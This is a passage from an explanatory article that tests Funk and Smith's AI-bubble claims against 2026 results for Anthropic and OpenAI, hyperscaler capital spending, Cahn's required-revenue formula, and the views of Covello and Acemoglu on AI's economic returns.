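Funk and Smith ranked profit above revenue all along, though their emphasis on profit in 2026, when revenue was growing quickly, can look like a change of standard. In their February 2026 column on the Super Bowl, they mocked investors who count users and added, "We prefer to count profits." The column also quotes their 2023 warning that "revenue is a means to the end, not the end". In November 2024, Funk wrote that he and Smith "emphasize revenues". They used revenue then because it made the comparison with 2000 possible, and low revenue was enough to rule out large profits.

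The 2026 results can be used to test the column's claim that the AI companies lose more money as they gain customers. OpenAI's first-quarter revenue and Anthropic's first-quarter operating loss are calculated from later results.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Anthropic's operating result | OpenAI's revenue | OpenAI's adjusted operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.8 billion | loss of about $1.7 billion | about $5.7 billion | not reported |
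| Second | $11.6 billion | profit of $974 million | $6.7 billion | loss of $10.1 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | loss of $567 million | $10.0 billion | loss of $10.9 billion |

An operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, taxes and gains or losses on investments. An adjusted operating result leaves out some of those costs, often the cost of shares given to employees, so OpenAI's losses would probably be larger on Anthropic's measure.

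OpenAI partly fits the claim. Its revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters and its costs by about $4.1 billion, so it lost more in total as it sold more. But its loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09, and the extra costs include work on future models. The figures better support what Funk and Smith say about the size of the losses. They wrote that OpenAI's forecast of $115 billion in cumulative losses by 2029 was probably too low, and at the pace of these two quarters OpenAI would lose that much in under three years.

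Anthropic's results contradict the claim. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, and it went from a loss to a profit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company attributed its return to a loss to having to buy expensive computing on short contracts and to $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

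Computing costs are more direct evidence. They were 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's securities filing. Even if Anthropic had used all of that computing to serve customers, and none to develop new models, customers would have paid well over what it cost. Anthropic must pay its cloud partners, staff and other bills from the remaining 42%, so it can earn money on its customers and still make a loss overall.

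Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss came from an accounting charge on its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable because investors thought Anthropic was worth more. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss, although no cash leaves the company and the charge has nothing to do with customers.

Anthropic is still not reliably profitable. It had an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of 2026, and its adjusted profit of $4.1 billion for that period leaves out share-based pay, which is a cost to shareholders. Funk and Smith also predicted that competition would keep profits down, and there are signs of that. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI cut its prices aggressively to win back growth. Anthropic has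 also committed to spending about $70 billion on computing and infrastructure in the year to September 2027, slightly more than its third-quarter run rate.

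## Data-center spending and the revenue needed to repay it

In his December 2024 Mind Matters article, Funk expected Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google to spend a combined total of more than $200 billion in 2024 and more than $300 billion in 2025. They spent well over both amounts, and their spending has kept rising.

| Year | Companies included | Capex |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | about $250 billion |
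| 2025 | the same four and Oracle | $412 billion |
| 2026, from company forecasts in October | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | $720 billion to $740 billion |

The totals for 2024 and 2026 come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the companies' accounts. Oracle spends the least of the five, so the other four must have spent at least four-fifths of the 2025 total, or $330 billion. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. Amazon and Google have said they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach $1 trillion.

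Companies spend some of this money on things other than AI products they will sell. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business, and Amazon also builds warehouses. Meta uses its data centers partly to choose which posts and advertisements people see, so advertising revenue can repay some of its spending without sales of AI products.

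### Cahn's formula

Funk relies on David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, for an estimate of the revenue that would justify the spending. In June 2024 Cahn published a three-step calculation in Sequoia's *AI’s $600B Question*. TechSpot gives the figures for each step.

1. Start with Nvidia's data-center revenue. Cahn used a forecast run rate of $150 billion for the end of 2024.
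2. Double it, because chips are only about half the cost of a data center. The rest pays for energy, buildings and backup generators. This gives $300 billion.
3. Double it again, so that the company selling the AI product earns a gross margin of 50%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the product, which here is computing. A company that spends $300 billion on computing must sell $600 billion of AI to keep half.

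Required revenue is N / (c × (1 − m)), where N is Nvidia's run rate, c is the chips' share of the cost and m is the gross margin. When c and m are both 0.5, required revenue is four times N.

Both 50% figures are round numbers, and the result is sensitive to them. If chips were 60% of the cost and the margin were 40%, the required revenue would be $417 billion. If the cloud company that owns the data center and the AI company that rents it each needed a 50% margin, it would be $1.2 trillion. Cahn first made the calculation in *AI's $200B Question* in September 2023. His 50% margin then covered only the company using the chips, and he noted that cloud companies would also need a profit. By 2026 he was using one 50% margin for both.

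Anthropic's accounts suggest that a 50% margin is not too high, since it had a 42% margin after computing costs in the third quarter of 2026 and still made a small operating loss. Its suppliers also profit from the computing they rent to it. If they keep more than about 14 cents of each dollar it pays them, the combined margin is above 50%.

Nvidia's sales have grown so much that the same formula now gives a far larger number. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion, or 93%, came from data centers. That is an annual run rate of $430 billion for data centers, and multiplying it by four gives a required revenue of about $1.7 trillion. Cahn uses forecasts for the coming months, and Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in its next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives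 growth* (2026). If data centers again supply 93% of it, the required revenue rises to $1.9 trillion.

A second way to estimate the revenue needed is to double the hyperscalers' capex once, for the margin. Cahn (2026) used both methods in July, in *AI's $1.5T Question*, and got $1.5 trillion each time. Doubling the October capex forecasts from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft still gives just under $1.5 trillion. The two methods cover different spending, because Nvidia also sells to many smaller companies and Google fills some of its data centers with chips it designed itself.

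### One year's revenue or several?

Funk wrote in Mind Matters in November 2024 that, according to Cahn, AI companies needed $600 billion in "annual AI software revenues". He compared this with the $17 billion they were earning. But Cahn's $600 billion is the revenue that one year's purchases must bring in over their working life. Cahn used the phrase "lifetime revenue" in 2023 and 2026.

Funk's mistake of treating the $600 billion as annual is understandable, because Cahn left the word "lifetime" out of his June 2024 article. Cahn also subtracted a year's AI revenue from the $600 billion there and called the difference a "$500B hole". Tom's Hardware made the same mistake as Funk in *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year*, and TechSpot called the $600 billion annual in one paragraph and lifetime in another.

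The two readings give the same figure if spending stays level for long enough. If chips last five years, one year's purchases must bring in $600 billion over that time, or $120 billion a year. If the companies buy the same amount every year, by the fifth year they have five sets of chips running, which together must bring in $600 billion a year. Funk's comparison of one year's capex with one year's revenue is therefore fair when spending is steady, but too harsh when spending is growing fast, because most of the chips are then new and have years of revenue ahead.

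Cahn has published four estimates about a year apart, which makes it possible to work out what AI companies needed to earn each year.

| Cahn's estimate | Lifetime revenue needed for that year's spending | Per year over five years | Per year for all chips so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $200 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| June 2024 | $600 billion | $120 billion | $160 billion |
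| June 2025 | $840 billion | $168 billion | $328 billion |
| July 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $300 billion | $628 billion |

In late 2024, therefore, the industry needed about $160 billion a year in revenue, not $600 billion. It was earning roughly a tenth of what it needed, rather than the 3% that Funk's figures implied. Revenue was still far too low, as Funk concluded.

Two years later, $600 billion a year is about right. Anthropic, OpenAI and the rest of Microsoft's AI business have a combined run rate of about $129 billion, or a fifth of the $628 billion. Revenue has grown faster than the requirement since 2024, but the annual shortfall has grown from about $140 billion to about $500 billion. The true shortfall is somewhat smaller, because the $129 billion leaves out Google and many smaller sellers. Cahn also says the running total would be more exact if it used actual spending over the past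 year instead of run rates, though he thinks $3 trillion in lifetime revenue is about right for everything built since ChatGPT.

The revenue needed depends heavily on how long the chips last. Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment, about 65% of its recent spending on technical infrastructure, generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centers seven to 40. If everything lasts six years, the revenue needed falls to about $520 billion a year. Cahn argued in 2024 that chips would lose value faster than buyers expected because Nvidia keeps bringing out better ones. If they earn money for only three years, the 2023 chips have already stopped earning, and the rest must bring in $980 billion a year.

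So far a shortage of computing power has helped owners of older chips. Cahn thought in June 2024 that the shortage was over and that companies were stockpiling. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that the company still had "demand that exceeds supply".

Cahn has become somewhat more hopeful. In *AI in 2026*, from December 2025, he still contrasted AI revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year with trillions in planned investment over five years. He predicted that data-center construction would face delays and that AI use would keep rising. By July 2026 he thought AI coding offered a clearer path to earning the money back, and wrote that "we should all stand in awe" of Anthropic's growth. He has never shared Funk's view that the technology will disappoint. In his 2024 article he expected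 overbuilding to hurt mainly investors, and cheap computing to help the startups that Sequoia invests in.

### Where Nvidia's customers get the money

Nvidia's data-center revenue more than doubled in a year, but Funk does not consider this good evidence of demand, because some of Nvidia's customers pay with money from investors and a few with money from Nvidia itself. He wrote about this circular financing in Mind Matters in December 2025, quoting an investment banker on X. One example was CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. According to the banker, CoreWeave uses Nvidia's money to buy Nvidia's chips, rents them back to Nvidia, and spends $20 billion against revenue of $5 billion.

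The banker also wrote that Nvidia had "invested $100 billion in OpenAI", but this was a planned investment, and Nvidia had not paid most of it. Funk wrote two months later that Nvidia "keeps waffling about funding OpenAI". Even if Nvidia had paid the full $100 billion in a single year and OpenAI had spent it all on Nvidia's chips, this would be less than a quarter of Nvidia's current data-center run rate. Loans and investments from Nvidia can't explain most of its sales.

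Funk has a stronger point about OpenAI's promises to other companies. His December article lists agreements worth $300 billion with Oracle, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave. In February 2026 he wrote in Mind Matters that OpenAI accounted for 45%, or about $280 billion, of Microsoft's $625 billion in bookings, meaning cloud services that customers have signed up for but not yet received. The four commitments total about $640 billion, nearly 13 times OpenAI's current run rate. The cloud companies order chips and buildings based on these contracts, but OpenAI can honor the contracts only if its revenue grows several times over or investors keep making up the difference.

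*Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $677 Billion Backlog Signals AI Ambition* (Scott, 2026) reports that Microsoft's bookings had grown to $677 billion by the autumn, up 73% in a year. OpenAI has been paying, but at the third quarter's rate of $10 billion a quarter, it would need seven years to use up $280 billion of services. If OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft could rent the computers to somebody else while the shortage lasts. But the most likely reason for OpenAI to stop paying is a general loss of confidence in AI, in which case other customers would cut back too.

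Large, profitable companies do most of the buying, which is the usual answer to Funk. About half of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024 came from the big cloud providers, according to Cahn. They could pay for the chips with earnings from advertising, software and ordinary cloud services. Companies in that position don't need money from OpenAI's investors or a bank to keep building.

That answer has become much weaker in 2026. Free cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in, minus its capex. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together had free cash flow of $62 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Chittum reports that Amazon's 12-month free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

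Alphabet reported a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter, but its capex of $51.4 billion was 121% of the cash its business brought in, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). It sold $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt, and $12.4 billion of stock. A European fine and a bill for chip inventory made the quarter worse than usual. Still, Alphabet must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December to meet its plan. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported the same negative cash flow, in a quarter when Alphabet's cloud sales had doubled.

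Alphabet can afford some debt and is widely expected to repay its notes, which puts it in a very different position from OpenAI. But since these companies now rely partly on lenders and shareholders, a fall in confidence could slow their data-center construction more quickly than it could have in 2024.

Capex also leaves out some of what the companies owe. Funk complained in February 2026 that companies were keeping debt off their accounts by leasing data centers from separate entities that borrow the money to build them. Meta has since committed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the sites from 2028 and 2029. Alphabet disclosed $924 billion in future purchase commitments, along with $152 billion in leases that have not yet begun and other obligations. These contracts make it harder for either company to cut its spending quickly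 if AI revenue is lower than expected.

### Covello and Acemoglu

Funk often cites two other skeptics, Jim Covello of the investment bank Goldman Sachs and Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024. He treats them as allies, but their arguments differ from his and from each other's.

In an argument Goldman Sachs published in June 2024, Covello asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve to justify about a trillion dollars of investment. He said the internet was cheap from the start and let an online bookseller undercut a chain that had to pay for shops, whereas AI used very expensive computing to do work that people did cheaply. His team found that AI could update the figures in the team's company models faster than an analyst, but at six times the cost. He also doubted that prices would fall far while Nvidia had so little competition.

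Covello nevertheless advised investors to keep their shares in companies that supply AI infrastructure, arguing that bubbles can take a long time to burst. This turned out to be good advice. In June 2026 he conceded that he had been wrong about consumer adoption, but said the returns on the investment had moved further away. The yearly shortfall in Cahn's figures has more than tripled since 2024, which supports Covello's second point.

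In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to productivity across the economy. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the average saving on those tasks.

- About 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, are ones that AI could help with.
- Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years. That makes 4.6% of all tasks.
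- AI reduces the labor cost of a task by about 27%, the average from two experiments. Labor is a little over half the cost of the work, so the total saving is about 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a total gain of 0.66% over the decade. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

The main objection is to the inputs. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and the 27% from experiments with early language models, which helped people write and answer customers' questions but could not carry out long tasks alone. If companies could profitably use AI for half of the suitable tasks, and it halved labor costs, the same multiplication would give 2.7%. In 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into Acemoglu's framework and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year,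 about ten times his result. Acemoglu also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could matter more than doing existing tasks more cheaply.

His estimate of 0.66% would be worth about $190 billion a year in the American economy, which produced about $29 trillion in 2024. The experiments measured time saved without subtracting the price of the AI, so $190 billion is about the most that American businesses could pay for AI on these tasks without losing money. The same percentage of a world economy of about $110 trillion is roughly $730 billion a year. That is more than the $628 billion a year that Cahn's figures require, but businesses would have to pay AI companies about 86% of the saving, and they would reach that saving only after ten years.

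Acemoglu could be right about productivity even if Funk is wrong about the bubble. AI companies can earn money without making the economy more productive, for example by selling subscriptions to people who use chatbots for company, or by taking advertising revenue from other websites. Covello could also be right that the returns are far off. If they arrive in 2032 and share prices already reflect the wait, there is no bubble in Funk's sense.

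AI might also become cheap and reliable, contrary to what Covello expected, and raise productivity ten times as much as Acemoglu calculated, while competition forces prices down to the cost of running the computers. Cahn gave airlines as an example of a business with high fixed costs where competition pushes prices down this way. Customers would then get nearly all the benefit, and Funk would be right that the shares had been worth far less than people paid.
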